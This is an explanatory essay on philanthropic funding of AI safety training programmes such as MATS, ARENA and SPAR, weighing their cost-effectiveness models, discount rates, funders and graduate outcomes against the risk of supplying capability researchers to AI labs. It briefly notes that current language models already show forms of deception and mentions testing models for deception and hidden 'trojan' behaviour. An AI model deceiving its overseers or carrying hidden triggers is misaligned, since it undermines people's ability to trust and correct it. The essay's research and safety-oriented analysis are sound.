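# Funding AI safety talent pipelines: the case for high leverage and the risk of supplying capability researchers to AI labs

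## What AI safety talent pipelines are and who pays for them

An AI safety talent pipeline is a chain of programmes that finds people who could work on AI safety, trains them and helps them get jobs. It runs from university clubs and online courses through bootcamps to paid research fellowships. Philanthropic funders pay much of the cost. They call this spending capacity-building, or field-building, because it increases the number of people who can work on a problem.

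The pipeline and the field it supplies are both young. The 80,000 Hours guide *AI safety fieldbuilding* reports that the number of people working full time on reducing risks from advanced AI grew from a few dozen in 2017 to more than a thousand by 2025. Some of the growth came from public interest in AI, but 80,000 Hours, a careers charity that is itself part of the pipeline, credits much of it to deliberate recruiting and training.

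Some trainees go on to work at frontier labs, the companies that develop the most capable AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. These labs employ safety researchers, but they also employ people to make the models more capable, so programs meant to train safety researchers may end up supplying capability researchers.

### Safety research and capabilities research

Safety research is work meant to keep AI systems from causing serious harm. It includes alignment (getting a system to pursue the goals its developers intend), evaluation (testing what a system can do and tends to do), interpretability (working out what happens inside it) and security. Capabilities research is work meant to make AI systems more powerful or more useful, whatever its effect on safety. Both definitions depend on the purpose of the work, which sometimes makes them hard to apply, because other people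 can use a result in ways its author never intended.

*Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023), by Hoagy Cunningham and four colleagues, is a clear example of safety research, and the fellowship programme MATS features it among its fellows' work. A single neuron in a language model often responds to several unrelated things, so studying neurons one by one explains little. The team trained a second network to rebuild the model's internal activity from a large set of "features", only a few of which could be active at once. These features were easier to interpret than those from other methods, and the team could identify which ones caused the model's behaviour on a test task. This work helps people see what happens inside a model without making the model more capable.

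For capabilities research, take an engineer who redesigns a training run so that the same computing power yields a stronger model.

Reinforcement learning from human feedback is both safety work and capabilities work. People compare pairs of answers from a model, and a second model learns from those comparisons to predict which answer a person would prefer. The first model is then trained to give answers that the second model scores highly. Safety researchers helped develop the method because nobody can write "do what the user actually wants" as a formula. It also helped turn awkward text predictors into chat assistants that people would pay for. Someone who improved the method in 2021 was perhaps trying to make models safer, but the work clearly contributed to both safety and capabilities.

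### From student group to job

The earliest stage is a student group or an online course, where participants mostly get teaching, contacts and career advice. The nonprofit Kairos runs the Pathfinder Fellowship, which gives organisers of university AI safety groups money, mentorship and other support. Its autumn 2025 round had 65 fellows at 51 universities in 11 countries. 80,000 Hours reports that BlueDot Impact, which has a staff of seven, has reached more than 7,000 people through its online courses since 2021, and that nearly 1,000 of them now work full time in AI safety.

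The next stage is the bootcamp, for people who can already program and want the engineering skills that research needs. ARENA, the Alignment Research Engineer Accelerator, ran its ninth round in London from 5 October to 6 November 2026, with around 30 places. It lasts five weeks, including an optional first week on neural network basics. ARENA pays no stipend but covers travel, visas, housing and food. Participants build and train a transformer, the kind of network behind today's language models, and study its internals. They spend a week on reinforcement learning, including the human-feedback method above, then a week on evaluating models and building AI agents, and finish with a one-week project of their own. Much of this training would be equally useful to a new hire on a capabilities team. ARENA screens for motive by looking for applicants who "genuinely care about AI safety", but graduates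 can use the skills in any job they take.

Mentored fellowships are the centre of the pipeline because they are where participants start producing research. The lighter version, the Supervised Program for Alignment Research (SPAR), is part-time and remote, and pairs each participant with an experienced mentor for a three-month project. Kairos runs SPAR, which had 309 participants on 80 projects in autumn 2025 and offered more than 130 projects in spring 2026.

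MATS (ML Alignment & Theory Scholars) is a more intensive programme. Stanford students started it as a part-time project, and it is now the best-known programme of its kind. The standard fellowship is 12 weeks of full-time research, mostly in Berkeley, with some fellows in London. Admission takes months and starts with a general application and a 20-minute reasoning test. Applicants to the empirical track who pass this stage may also have to take a coding assessment of three to five hours. Mentors then interview candidates and rank the ones they want, candidates rank mentors, and a matching process determines the offers.

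Fellows meet a mentor for at least an hour a week. Most also meet weekly with a MATS research manager, who helps with strategy and clears obstacles. Fellows usually submit a research plan midway and present their results at a symposium at the end. Mentors choose how to assign projects. According to MATS's *Autumn 2026*, mentors in the stream run by Anthropic researchers pitch projects at the start, fellows have about a week to try some out, and in the second week each fellow joins a project under the mentor who pitched it.

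MATS offers its fellows generous terms. The cohort that starts on 19 January 2027 will get a stipend of $6,400 a month, or $19,200 over three months, up from $15,000 for the same length of time in summer 2026. MATS also covers housing, meals and travel. Technical fellows can use up to $16,000 a month in computing power, and other fellows up to $8,000.

MATS's intake has also grown. In *Summer 2026*, MATS announced its largest cohort to that date, with 120 fellows and 100 mentors. It then added its first autumn cohort, which ran for ten weeks and ended on 4 December, as part of a move to three fellowships a year. MATS counted 446 fellows over four years at the start of 2026, and 631 alumni by the time it was recruiting for winter 2027.

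Other fellowships are similar but have different terms. *AI Research & AI Safety Programs Map* (Larkin, 2026), a directory for people outside the usual hiring routes, covers LASR Labs, ERA and Astra. Pivotal takes about 25 fellows at a time.

| Programme | Place | Length | What fellows receive |
|---|---|---|---|
| LASR Labs | London | 13 weeks | £15,000, food, office space, travel support |
| ERA | Cambridge, UK | 10 weeks | Stipend, meals, transport, visas, research expenses |
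| Astra | Berkeley | 5 months | $8,400 a month, plus other support |
| Pivotal | London | 9 weeks | Weekly meetings with a mentor and a research manager; up to 6 months' extension for strong projects |

Larkin cites an estimate that selective full-time programmes accept 3 to 10% of applicants, while part-time remote programmes accept closer to 20%.

After the 12-week main programme, MATS fellows can apply for an extension of 6 to 12 months. MATS pays extension fellows $7,680 a month and continues their mentoring and computing budget. More than 80% of applicants receive an extension, and in its terms for summer 2026 MATS put the share of all fellows who continue at about 75%. Even the shortest extension costs about $46,000 in stipend, more than twice the stipend for the main programme. A funder who budgets only for the first 12 weeks will therefore greatly underestimate the cost of a fellowship.

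In August 2026 MATS opened applications for a residency of 6 to 24 months for experienced researchers, with up to 30 places a year. Larkin gives the pay as $155,000 to $285,000 a year. One track is partly for MATS alumni "temporarily unable to join a frontier lab", which implies that MATS regards a lab job as an ordinary next step for some of its alumni.

The last stage is a job, and employers include small nonprofits such as Redwood Research, government bodies such as the UK AI Security Institute, universities, and the labs. Few people pass through every stage in order. Adam Kaufman, for example, joined a reading group run by Harvard's AI safety club and met Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research at a retreat. He then did MATS at Redwood, took time off university and stayed on as an employee, without attending a bootcamp. Others attend several programmes. ARENA lists MATS, LASR and Pivotal among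 the places its alumni go next. One person can therefore appear in the success figures of three or four programmes, each with a different funder.

### Who pays

Coefficient Giving, a philanthropic organisation until recently called Open Philanthropy, is the largest funder of AI safety work. It reports that its capacity-building team gave away more than $150 million in 2025. The team has 11 staff, a third of the organisation's AI grantmaking capacity. It now works mostly on AI, but its remit is global catastrophic risks in general, so not all of the money went to AI. Its grantees include MATS, BlueDot Impact, 80,000 Hours, university groups and Constellation, the Berkeley research centre that runs Astra.

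The other philanthropic funders are much smaller. 80,000 Hours names Longview Philanthropy as a supporter of field-building projects. The Long-Term Future Fund makes grants to individuals. One recipient, Marius Hobbhahn, used its money to start safety research on the side in 2022, did MATS the next year and then founded Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception. The Future of Life Institute also funds research. As a rough guide to the funders' relative size, one tracking project found Open Philanthropy credited in 120 published safety papers, the Long-Term Future Fund in 10 and the Future of Life Institute in 8. These figures cover research, not training, but nothing suggests that training money is spread more evenly.

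This concentration matters to other potential donors. If Coefficient Giving would have filled a programme's budget anyway, a smaller donor who fills it first has in effect paid for whatever Coefficient Giving funds instead.

Some labs also run their own programmes, such as the Anthropic Fellows Program, which accepted about 1.6% of more than 2,000 applicants, according to an estimate Larkin relays. Researchers from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI also mentor MATS fellows, so a charity pays a fellow's living costs while a lab's researcher directs the fellow's work.

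### How many people work in the field

According to the latest count, from September 2025, about 600 people worked full time on technical AI safety and about 500 on non-technical work such as policy and advocacy, up from roughly 300 and 100 in 2022. The technical workforce had grown by about 21% a year since 2010.

These numbers are rough. The count covers organisations known for safety work and estimates their staffing largely from their websites, so it misses many academics and others who do safety research under another name. A researcher at one Berkeley centre complained that it listed 10 people there when 18 would be more accurate. It also overcounts some broad policy institutes, where only part of the staff work on the risks in question. If nearly 1,000 BlueDot alumni alone hold full-time safety jobs, then either the field is well above 1,100 people or BlueDot defines a safety job more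 loosely than the count does, and probably both are true.

Even a doubled count looks small next to the pipeline's output. 80,000 Hours reports an estimate by Kairos and Constellation that programmes will train around 2,000 AI safety research fellows in 2026, along with about 300 fellows in other kinds of work. Many of the 2,000 are presumably part-time, and some people may be counted twice. But at 21% growth, the technical organisations in the count would add only about 130 posts in a year. Of the remaining fellows, some return to their degrees or old jobs, some find academic posts that the count leaves out, and some go to the labs.

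### The two claims

Supporters claim that this spending has unusual leverage, meaning that bringing other people into safety research produces more research than spending the same money on research directly. Critics claim that the spending supplies AI labs with staff, some of whom speed up the technology the funder is worried about. Both could be right about a programme that cheaply produces ten safety researchers and two capabilities researchers. Whether to fund it would then depend on how much harm the two capabilities researchers do.

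The best-known statement of the second claim is a comparison the blogger Scott Alexander made in 2022. Alexander asked readers to imagine that oil companies and environmental activists all belonged to one "fossil fuel community", in which Exxon and Shell worked on fossil fuel capabilities, Greenpeace worked on fossil fuel safety, and everybody went to the same parties. Alexander thought AI safety worked like this. Two of the biggest safety teams were inside DeepMind and OpenAI, and people worried about AI risk had helped to found all three leading labs.

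Alexander ended up opposing a break with the labs, though people who quote the comparison tend to leave this out. He argued that a campaign against the labs would do the most damage to the companies that cared most about safety and let companies that cared less take the lead. Safety researchers would also lose access to the newest models and the goodwill of the AI researchers they hoped to recruit.

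Alexander was writing about the movement as a whole and said little about training. By 2023 critics were raising the same worry about training programmes. They objected that field-builders were growing the movement too fast, producing more would-be safety researchers than there were jobs for, and drawing talented people towards AI who then went into capabilities work. 80,000 Hours accepts that field-building can steer people into harmful work and says it has seen this happen, but judges such cases much rarer than the good ones. 80,000 Hours does field-building itself, and it bases this judgement on what its staff have seen rather than on a count of graduates.

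## Estimating how much safety research a training grant buys

The claim that training has unusual leverage rests on what its supporters call the multiplier argument. Asya Bergal, who works on Coefficient Giving's capacity-building team, sets it out in *The case for AI safety capacity-building work* (2026). Suppose you can spend some time on safety work yourself, or spend the same time trying to persuade an equally talented friend to do safety work for the rest of their life. If the friend agrees, two people spend their careers on safety instead of one, minus the time you spent persuading, so your lifetime impact nearly doubles.

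The case for recruiting over doing research yourself depends on how good your own work would have been, how readily people change careers, and whether the people who change are as able as you. Supporters find it persuasive because the break-even point is low. Suppose you spend one year of a 40-year career recruiting. Let x be the number of equally able people who join only because of that year, counting a 50% chance of one person as half a person. Direct work gives 40 years of research. Recruiting gives your remaining 39 years plus 39 years from each recruit, or 39 + 39x. The two are equal when x is 1/39, or about 0.026, so even a one-in-twenty chance of recruiting one equally able person yields more research than the year you gave up.

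Bergal calls this the naive version of the case and mostly defends the premise about careers, using surveys and personal accounts of what led people into the field. Bergal admits to having no rigorous way to compare the value of the work forgone, but has an intuition that many of the people whom larger organisations such as Apollo, METR and Redwood are now hiring could help found or lead a capacity-building organisation, and would do more good that way. When Bergal raised this with Buck Shlegeris, who runs Redwood, Shlegeris did not know how many of them could do this. Shlegeris also thought it very unclear whether Redwood's approach or MATS's had done more to increase safety research, though MATS looked at least competitive.

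In 2021 Bergal split the working week between technical safety grants and capacity-building grants, then moved to capacity-building full time, partly because it seemed several times more impactful, maybe ten times. Bergal adds that opportunities in technical grantmaking look significantly better now. This is a grantmaker's impression of their own programme, so it deserves some discount, but it gives an idea of how much more impact the field's largest funder has expected from capacity-building than from technical grants.

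### The Center for AI Safety's cost model

A funder choosing between research and recruiting spends money rather than time, and so needs to know how much research each option yields per dollar. In 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit that does both research and field-building, published a model for estimating this. *Cost-effectiveness of student programs for AI safety research* explains the method and applies it to four programmes.

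The model's unit is the quality-adjusted research year, or QARY. One QARY is 2,000 hours of work, done now, by a research scientist of average ability among machine-learning researchers, at peak productivity, on a topic as relevant to safety as adversarial robustness. (Adversarial robustness is the study of how to stop deliberately altered inputs from fooling a model.) Other work counts for more or less. The formula for each participant is:

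QARYs = E × A × ∫₀⁶⁰ h(t) × r(t) × p(t) × d(t) × s(t) dt

The integral adds up the participant's research over the 60 years after the programme begins.

| Factor | What it measures | Values the Center used |
|---|---|---|
| E, scientist-equivalence | Worth of an hour's work by this type of researcher, relative to a research scientist's | Professor 10, scientist 1, engineer 0.1, PhD student 0.1 |
| A, ability | Research ability relative to the machine-learning average | About 0.9 to 1.5 for people in student programmes |
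| h, labour | Time spent on research, where 1 is a full year | Depends on career stage |
| r, relevance | Worth of the topic relative to adversarial robustness | 0 for topics of little relevance to safety, 10 for detecting hidden "trojan" behaviour in models |
| p, productivity | Output relative to the researcher's own peak | About 0.5 midway through a PhD |
| d, time discount | Worth of research at time t relative to research today | Falls by 20% a year |
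| s, staying in AI | Chance that the person still works in AI | Falls over a career |

The benefit of a programme is the number of quality-adjusted research years (QARYs) its participants produce with it, minus the number they would have produced without it. Dividing this benefit by the programme's cost in millions of dollars gives QARYs per $1 million.

The Center starts with a simple case. A programme spends $200,000 on 10 undergraduates of average ability, each with a 2% chance of becoming a research scientist (E = 0.02). They graduate in 2 years and retire 60 years from now, which leaves 58 years of work. They study adversarial robustness with the programme and something irrelevant to safety without it. Every other factor stays at 1.

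- With the programme, each student produces 0.02 × 58 = 1.16 QARYs.
- Without it, each student produces 0.
- The programme therefore gains 10 × 1.16 = 11.6 QARYs.
- At a cost of $0.2 million, that is 58 QARYs per $1 million.

The example assumes that none of these students would have found safety research on their own. If half of the eventual scientists would have done so anyway, the estimate falls to 29.

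### What the model gave for real programmes

The Atlas Fellowship brought selected high school students together for 10 days and gave them scholarships. The summer course taught machine-learning safety to undergraduates. The student group is an invented composite of well-funded groups at top universities. The stipends paid undergraduates who already had a safety research opportunity. The Center also ran the model on events for working researchers, including a workshop at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. For comparison, it estimated the yield from funding a scientist for one year or a PhD student for five.

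The last two columns turn the results into multipliers, by dividing each figure by the yield from funding a scientist or a PhD student.

| Use of the money | Cost | QARYs | QARYs per $1M | Multiplier against a scientist | Multiplier against a PhD student |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atlas Fellowship | $9,000,000 | 43 | 4.7 | 0.03 | 0.1 |
| Summer course | $330,000 | 6.4 | 19 | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| One PhD student | $250,000 | 8.7 | 35 | 0.2 | 1 |
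| Student group | $350,000 | 50 | 140 | 0.8 | 4 |
| One scientist | $500,000 | 84 | 170 | 1 | 5 |
| Undergraduate stipends | $50,000 | 17 | 340 | 2 | 10 |
| NeurIPS workshop | $110,000 | 360 | 3,300 | 19 | 94 |

On these numbers, training programs differ too much to share a single multiplier. Atlas produced about a thirtieth as much research per dollar as hiring a scientist would have, while the stipends produced twice as much as hiring. Atlas did badly mainly because it spent a lot on each participant, and the summer course did badly mainly because it had little effect on what its students went on to study.

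The workshop's high score comes from its low cost, about $200 per participant, and from the professors who attended, each of whom counts as ten scientists. The Center assumed that attending such an event very slightly shifts a person's later research. The entire 3,300 figure depends on that shift, which would be hard to detect, let alone measure. The figure is also a poor guide to spending larger sums. The same model gave 29,000 QARYs per $1 million to a conference social that cost $5,200, but nobody could get 29,000 QARYs by spending $1 million on it.

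### How much of this is guesswork

The Center said that most of its inputs were "imputed second-hand following a short moment of thought". It then adjusted them to fit each other and the views of its staff and outside practitioners. The key organisers of Atlas were too busy to discuss their numbers, so the Center leaned towards optimism where it was very unsure.

The estimate depends most on the relevance scores. In the model, a 10% chance of moving a student from a worthless topic to one worth 100 counts the same as a 1% chance of moving them to one worth 1,000. Researchers disagree about which safety topics are useful at all, and *Cost-effectiveness of student programs for AI safety research* says that two reasonable views could produce estimates that differ by a factor of a thousand. By contrast, when the Center moderately varied its assumptions about job prospects, fixed costs or wages,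 the results changed by less than a factor of about three.

One reader asked which inputs came from the Center's own opinions and which from evidence such as participant surveys. Others were puzzled that, in the comparison with direct funding, one scientist could produce 84 research years in a single year. The Center had assumed that the funded scientist was ten times as able as the average researcher and worked on a topic ten times as relevant as adversarial robustness. Multiplying these gives 100, and discounting within the year reduces it to 84. Another reader found that every ability setting in the published code was equal to one and asked where the tenfold ability came from.

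The model's results depend on the assumptions that a funder can reliably pick a scientist ten times better than average and that training programmes mostly attract people of roughly average ability. If the scientist were only average too, direct funding would yield about 17 QARYs per $1 million instead of 170. The multiplier for stipends would rise from 2 to 20, and the summer course would roughly break even. Most funders can't count on spotting exceptional researchers who are short of money, but a funder who can should probably fund them first.

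The model also omits the value of policy work and any harm from participants who go into capabilities research. It weights research engineers at 0.1, so ten from a bootcamp like ARENA would count as much as one scientist. That weight seems too low when so much research now consists of running experiments on large models, although AI systems are also taking over much of the engineering.

### The research discount rate

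The Center's last step was to adjust for productivity, people leaving AI and the discount rate, which cut the estimate for undergraduate stipends from 18,000 QARYs per $1 million to 340. The discount rate accounted for a large part of the cut. A student midway through a first degree might finish a PhD in roughly eight years, and at a discount rate of 20% a year, research done then is worth 0.8⁸, or about 17%, of the same research today.

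In the simple example, the 20% rate reduces the 58 years of work to the equivalent of 2.9, so $1 million buys 2.9 QARYs instead of 58. The next table shows the results for other rates and starting dates. Each entry is the present value, in research years, of the work of someone who works full time at constant productivity from the starting date until 60 years from now.

| Discount rate | Starts now | Starts in 1 year | Starts in 2 years | Starts in 8 years |
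|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 60 | 59 | 58 | 52 |
| 10% | 9.5 | 8.5 | 7.7 | 4.1 |
| 20% | 4.5 | 3.6 | 2.9 | 0.8 |
| 30% | 2.8 | 2.0 | 1.4 | 0.2 |

With no discount, it hardly matters whether a programme trains a 16-year-old or a postdoc, but at an annual discount rate of 20%, someone who can start in a year is worth nearly five times as much as someone who needs eight. This is partly why Atlas did so badly, and why the student group, which included PhD students, ranked first at very high discount rates and joint last at very low ones.

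The Center justified the 20% rate by arguing that new research topics often grow exponentially at first, so people who arrive early have an outsized influence on where a topic goes. It suggested that if interpretability research had begun a year earlier, the field might now have 20% more researchers. It also thought 30% was plausible, and shorter timelines to very powerful AI would raise the rate. The 20% figure happens to be close to the 21% a year at which the technical safety workforce has grown.

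Others think the discount rate should be lower, or even negative, because the most useful safety work may need models and concepts that don't exist yet. If research gains 20% in value each year, a year of research today is worth less than a quarter of a year of research done eight years from now. The Center replied that current language models already show forms of deception, and that methods for testing models should carry over to later systems. The argument for waiting has weakened since 2023, because researchers now have far more capable systems to study.

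A 20% discount rate also weakens the multiplier argument, because a year spent recruiting uses up the most valuable year of your career and the recruit starts a year late. For the year to be worthwhile, you now need at least a 25% chance of winning over an equally able colleague (x = 0.25), up from 2.6%. If you were certain to win one over, the year would multiply your impact by 1.6 instead of almost 2, which is still a good return.

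A high discount rate does favour programmes in one respect, because it raises the relative value of starting people sooner. At a 20% rate, a fellowship that brings someone into safety research a year early adds a fifth as much value as one that recruits someone who would never have entered the field. With no discount, it would add less than a fiftieth as much. A funder with short timelines should therefore give programmes more credit for speeding people up.

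These adjustments greatly reduce an estimate for AI Safety Camp, another research training programme. It began with a cost of $30,000 per new researcher and 10 years of work from each, which gives 333 research years per $1 million. Discounting at 20% a year reduces each researcher's 10 years to about 4.5. Counting only half of the recruits, assuming the rest become engineers, leaves about 75 research years per $1 million. If those recruits take three years to enter the field, that total halves again.

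### Short timelines and automated research

Human research could stop adding much once AI systems do it better, a harsher outcome than the gradual decline in value that the discount rate implies. Funders have to take this possibility seriously because, as of late 2026, AI writes most of the code at the leading labs and does a growing share of their research.

A commenter on Bergal's essay estimated that perhaps half of the people who begin safety work in the next year will always be worse at AI research than the best models available, because the models will improve faster than these people learn. The commenter expected AI to outperform top human experts by 2028, and would already put less money into the early stages of the talent pipeline.

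Suppose human safety research matters for T more years and then not at all, and ignore discounting within that period. A year of recruiting leaves you and each recruit with T − 1 years of research. Recruiting beats a year of direct work when x is greater than 1/(T − 1).

| Years for which human research still matters | Equally able recruits needed from one year's recruiting |
|---|---|
| 40 | 0.03 |
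| 10 | 0.11 |
| 5 | 0.25 |
| 3 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 1 |

A five-year window sets the same threshold as a 20% discount rate, so the Center's model already comes close to assuming short timelines. Even with two years left, a staff member who recruits more than one good researcher a year contributes more than they would by doing research themselves. One person talking to friends would struggle to reach that rate, but a fellowship that takes 120 people at a time may manage it. The calculation leaves out stipends, computing power and mentors' time, which a funder would need to add.

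It also assumes that recruits are useful after a year, and the case for training under short timelines depends on that. When a reader asked about timelines, Bergal answered that people, including some university students, often go from first getting involved to doing useful work in less than a year, so most capacity-building still looks very good. Bergal conceded that short timelines somewhat weaken the case for programmes aimed at high school students, though another commenter replied that even they are sometimes useful within a year.

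This is plausible for the participants programme staff remember. MATS fellows do research from their first weeks, and some produce papers. But Bergal was reporting an impression and did not say what share of participants become useful that quickly, or how useful they are. People who make progress quickly are also easier to notice than people who drift away. A funder could ask a programme for the median time from admission to a first piece of research that someone else has used, which would be a better measure than any in the essay.

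Other commenters questioned the focus on research. One argued that people in AI safety have most of their impact by helping others understand how AI is developing and what is at stake, and very little through their research. On that view, a newcomer who can't match a model at running experiments may still be worth training. The commenter who had raised the objection agreed that it applies much less to policy and communications. But newcomers who can't contribute to research may struggle to find mentors and collaborators, who would gain little from working with them.

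AI tools could help newcomers too, by filling gaps in their skills and letting one person direct many agents. This raises the multiplier only if newcomers gain more than experienced researchers do. If everyone's output triples, training and direct funding both become three times as productive, and the ratio between them doesn't change. Funders can also now buy computing power for AI agents that work under an existing researcher, which makes direct funding a stronger alternative to training than it was in 2023.

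These arguments count against slow routes more than against training in general. They apply strongly to programmes for school students and to advice to begin a five-year PhD, but less to a three-month fellowship for people who already have research experience. Courses that mainly teach participants to write code probably lose value faster than those that teach them to choose a problem or to tell when a result is wrong.

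### Who pays the researcher afterwards

The QARY comparison omits a cost. The $500,000 for a scientist pays for the research itself, while the $50,000 for undergraduate stipends only gets students started. The model still counts the students' later research as a benefit of the programme, though other people will have to fund that research for decades.

Suppose it costs $100,000 to produce one extra safety researcher, who then works for five years at $200,000 a year. If we count only the training, each year of research costs $20,000, a tenth of what it costs to hire someone already trained, which gives a multiplier of 10. If the same donors must also pay the salary, each year costs $220,000, and the multiplier drops to about 0.9.

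Both figures can be reasonable, because the multiplier depends heavily on whether money or people are in shorter supply. The first makes sense when someone else, such as a university or a government, will pay the salary, or when donors have more money than they can find good people to spend it on. The second makes sense when trained people are already available and lack only funding.

Coefficient Giving's technical safety grants grew from $40 million in 2024 to more than $140 million in 2025, while the team that makes them tripled in size. Julian Hazell, who works there on AI governance and policy, reported that the impact per dollar stayed about the same. Evidently there had been good projects that nobody had the time to assess. Hazell estimated that 30 to 60 people worldwide seriously evaluate AI safety grants. This suggests that grantmakers were scarcer than researchers in 2025, and that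 training a few dozen grantmakers might have done more than training a few hundred researchers. But if funding grows much further, the supply of fundable researchers could run out quickly.

### Will money from Anthropic make people scarce?

Many in the field expect those sums to come from Anthropic. In *Front-Load Giving Because of Anthropic Donors?* (2025), Jeff Kaufman, who works in biosecurity, noted that many Anthropic employees share the outlook of effective altruism, a movement that tries to direct money where it does the most good. If the company went public, they might give away billions. Kaufman concluded that like-minded donors should give sooner, before the new money funded the best opportunities. A commenter on Bergal's essay argued that training programmes should start early, because when money is plentiful the shortage is of good people and projects to fund, and these take time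 to develop.

Kaufman estimated the amount cautiously. He assumed a valuation of $300 billion, and forecasters at the time expected Anthropic to go public around June 2027. Anthropic listed in November 2026 at about $1.5 trillion. Canelakes (2026) examined the resulting promises for Fortune in *'Voluntary, revocable'*.

| Source | Approximate value | Obstacles |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Public Benefit Fund | $74 billion | No timetable for grants |
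| Shares pledged by employees | $23 billion, plus $53 billion in company matching | Most holders cannot sell for up to 180 days |
| Seven founders' pledges of 80% of their shares | $112 billion | Not legally binding; founders wait up to 365 days to sell most of their shares |

These values move with the share price, and the table mixes prices from different days, so they should not be added up.

Very little of this has turned into grants. Canelakes lists $50 million for Bay Area nonprofits, and the first $500,000 went to groups including a food bank and a toy programme. Anthropic has also promised $200 million for work on AI's effects on jobs and $150 million for a fellowship that helps nonprofits use AI, and has given $40 million to a group that campaigns for AI safeguards. None of these is a programme to train safety researchers. Pollard (2026) reports in *Anthropic's record IPO raises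 hopes for a charitable windfall* that many employees cannot sell or give away most of their shares until next spring, and that nonprofits are not counting on an immediate windfall.

Employees have had one earlier chance to raise cash, in February 2026, when Anthropic let current and former staff sell up to $6 billion of shares. But Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they'll give away billions. Where will it go?* (2026) reported that buyers were struggling to find people willing to sell. Some staff have surely given to safety groups already, though there is no public total. Employees can also put shares into donor-advised funds, which hold money for charity but have no deadline for paying it out.

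The money also won't all go to AI safety. Pollard found that charities for the poor and for animals were preparing for it too. Transformer expected safety research groups to be among the main beneficiaries, along with political campaigns and global health. But a small share would be enough to change the field. One per cent of the employees' own pledges is $230 million, more than Coefficient Giving's capacity-building team gave away in 2025.

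The field lost a major funder in 2022, when the Future Fund, which gave away money from the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, collapsed along with the exchange. Nonprofits that had relied on its promised grants were left without them, and some people had already left their jobs to start safety projects. Anthropic's shares come from a real business, and nobody is likely to claw back donations as happened after FTX's fraud. But a fall in the share price or a change of heart among donors could still leave newly trained researchers without funding, and fellowships already train far more people each year than there are new posts at the known safety organisations.

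The timing favours training now. The employees' 180 days end in mid-May 2027. A MATS fellow who starts in January and stays for a six-month extension will finish around October, when donors may have begun to spend. A funder can reasonably back a cohort on that schedule, provided existing funders and employers could fund or hire most of its graduates if the new money came late.

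## Checking what programmes changed and where their graduates went

To estimate what a training grant buys, you need to know what work each participant does now and what they would have done without the programme (the counterfactual). Programmes mostly publish participants' current work and leave readers to infer whether the training changed their careers. A fellow who now works at Redwood is no gain if they would have got there anyway. Equally, a programme did little harm by training someone who now builds stronger models at a frontier lab if that person was going there in any case.

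### What people say influenced them

Coefficient Giving's capacity-building team surveyed the field in 2020 and 2023, and Bergal reports some of the results in the essay that sets out the multiplier argument. The respondents worked on global catastrophic risks or seemed likely to, and they included staff of AI labs, policy organisations and capacity-building groups. The team asked them to list, without prompting, the four most important influences on their careers. They could name anything, and the answers included "my partner". Of the 329 people in the 2023 survey, 60% named at least one programme or organisation that the team was funding.

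| Influence named in the top four | People | Share |
|---|---|---|
| A university group | 82 | 25% |
| 80,000 Hours | 66 | 20% |
| Effective altruism conferences | 38 | 12% |
| Eliezer Yudkowsky's writing | 37 | 11% |
| Redwood Research, mostly its bootcamps | 9 | 3% |
| MATS | 6 | 2% |
| Atlas Fellowship | 6 | 2% |

The table is a poor guide to which programmes work best, because few people had been through MATS by 2023, while student groups and 80,000 Hours had reached far more. A fair comparison would divide each programme's count by the number of people it reached, and then by its cost. Atlas, which did badly in the Center for AI Safety's model, got as many mentions as MATS.

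Bergal acknowledges that the team found respondents in an ad hoc way, partly through capacity-building organisations. People answering a funder's survey may also have had that funder's grantees in mind. The answers mostly describe influences from 2020 to 2022, when many more people came to AI safety through effective altruism than do now.

A bigger problem for a funder who wants to use the 60% in a multiplier is that the survey sampled only people who were already in the field or close to it. Someone who joined a university group, lost interest and became a lawyer could not have been included. The survey therefore measures how many people with successful careers had been through funded programmes, but the funder needs to know what share of all participants go on to such careers.

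Careers also have several causes. Neel Nanda, a senior research scientist at Google DeepMind, told Bergal that finance had been the default plan. Nanda's list of influences includes a Harry Potter fan novel, a summer camp, the effective altruism group at Cambridge, a call with 80,000 Hours, and a year of safety internships taken instead of a job at the trading firm Jane Street. The camp, the group and 80,000 Hours could each reasonably claim to have helped, so a funder who added up their claims would count one career three times.

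### What MATS alumni say would not have happened

MATS asked its alumni more directly what difference the programme had made. In early and mid-2024 it surveyed alumni of its first four programmes, which ran from winter 2021–22 to summer 2023, and 72 (46%) replied. Of these, 68% had published alignment research during the programme or since. Seventy-eight per cent said their publication "possibly" or "probably" would not have happened without the programme.

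An alumnus who saw a one-in-five chance that they would never have written their publication without MATS could honestly choose "possibly", so the 78% doesn't measure the share of publications that MATS caused. The most common type of publication was a post on the forum LessWrong, rather than a paper.

The answers about speed are easier to use. One in ten respondents said MATS had brought publication forward by more than six months, and another 14% said one to six months. At a 20% annual discount rate, starting a whole career six months earlier is worth about a tenth as much as recruiting a new person, and publishing one paper earlier is worth less.

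Alumni also credited MATS with helping them find work. Just over half had applied for a job and got past the first round of interviews, and only 8% of this group said MATS hadn't helped them progress. About half cited research or technical skills, and 38% cited having something on their CV that employers recognised. But alumni who were helped by MATS might have got their jobs without it.

The founders gave stronger testimony. MATS reports that one alumnus wrote that Apollo Research would not exist without the programme, and another said there would probably have been no version of Cadenza Labs, a new alignment organisation. The founder of Timaeus, a research group, said more cautiously that something like its research agenda would probably have appeared anyway, but more than a year later. In a recruitment post for its ninth programme, MATS said that 10% of its pre-2025 alumni had co-founded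 a safety or security start-up that was still active. If a few new organisations account for much of a programme's value, their founders' testimony matters more than any average across alumni, though founders may overstate the effect of a programme that gave them their start.

Some alumni were less positive. One would probably not have gone into technical research without MATS, but was less than 70% sure that the change was good. Another felt out of place in the field afterwards and became less involved. People with that experience are presumably less likely to fill in the survey.

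In the same survey, 30% of alumni said they would have taken part without a stipend. Thomas-Walters (2026), in *Do AI safety talent programmes work?*, considers this possibly the most significant finding in the MATS report. People willing to do a research fellowship unpaid are the most likely to have entered safety research without it, so MATS may be crediting its programme with results that come from whom it selects.

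This is a good reason to distrust the raw job figures, but a motivated researcher may still lack a mentor. Ryan Kidd, who co-directs MATS, describes the realistic alternative as junior researchers getting a grant, moving to a research hub and hoping that somebody answers their emails. Some would succeed. The 30% figure shows that many fellows didn't need a stipend to persuade them, but not how many could have managed without the rest of the programme.

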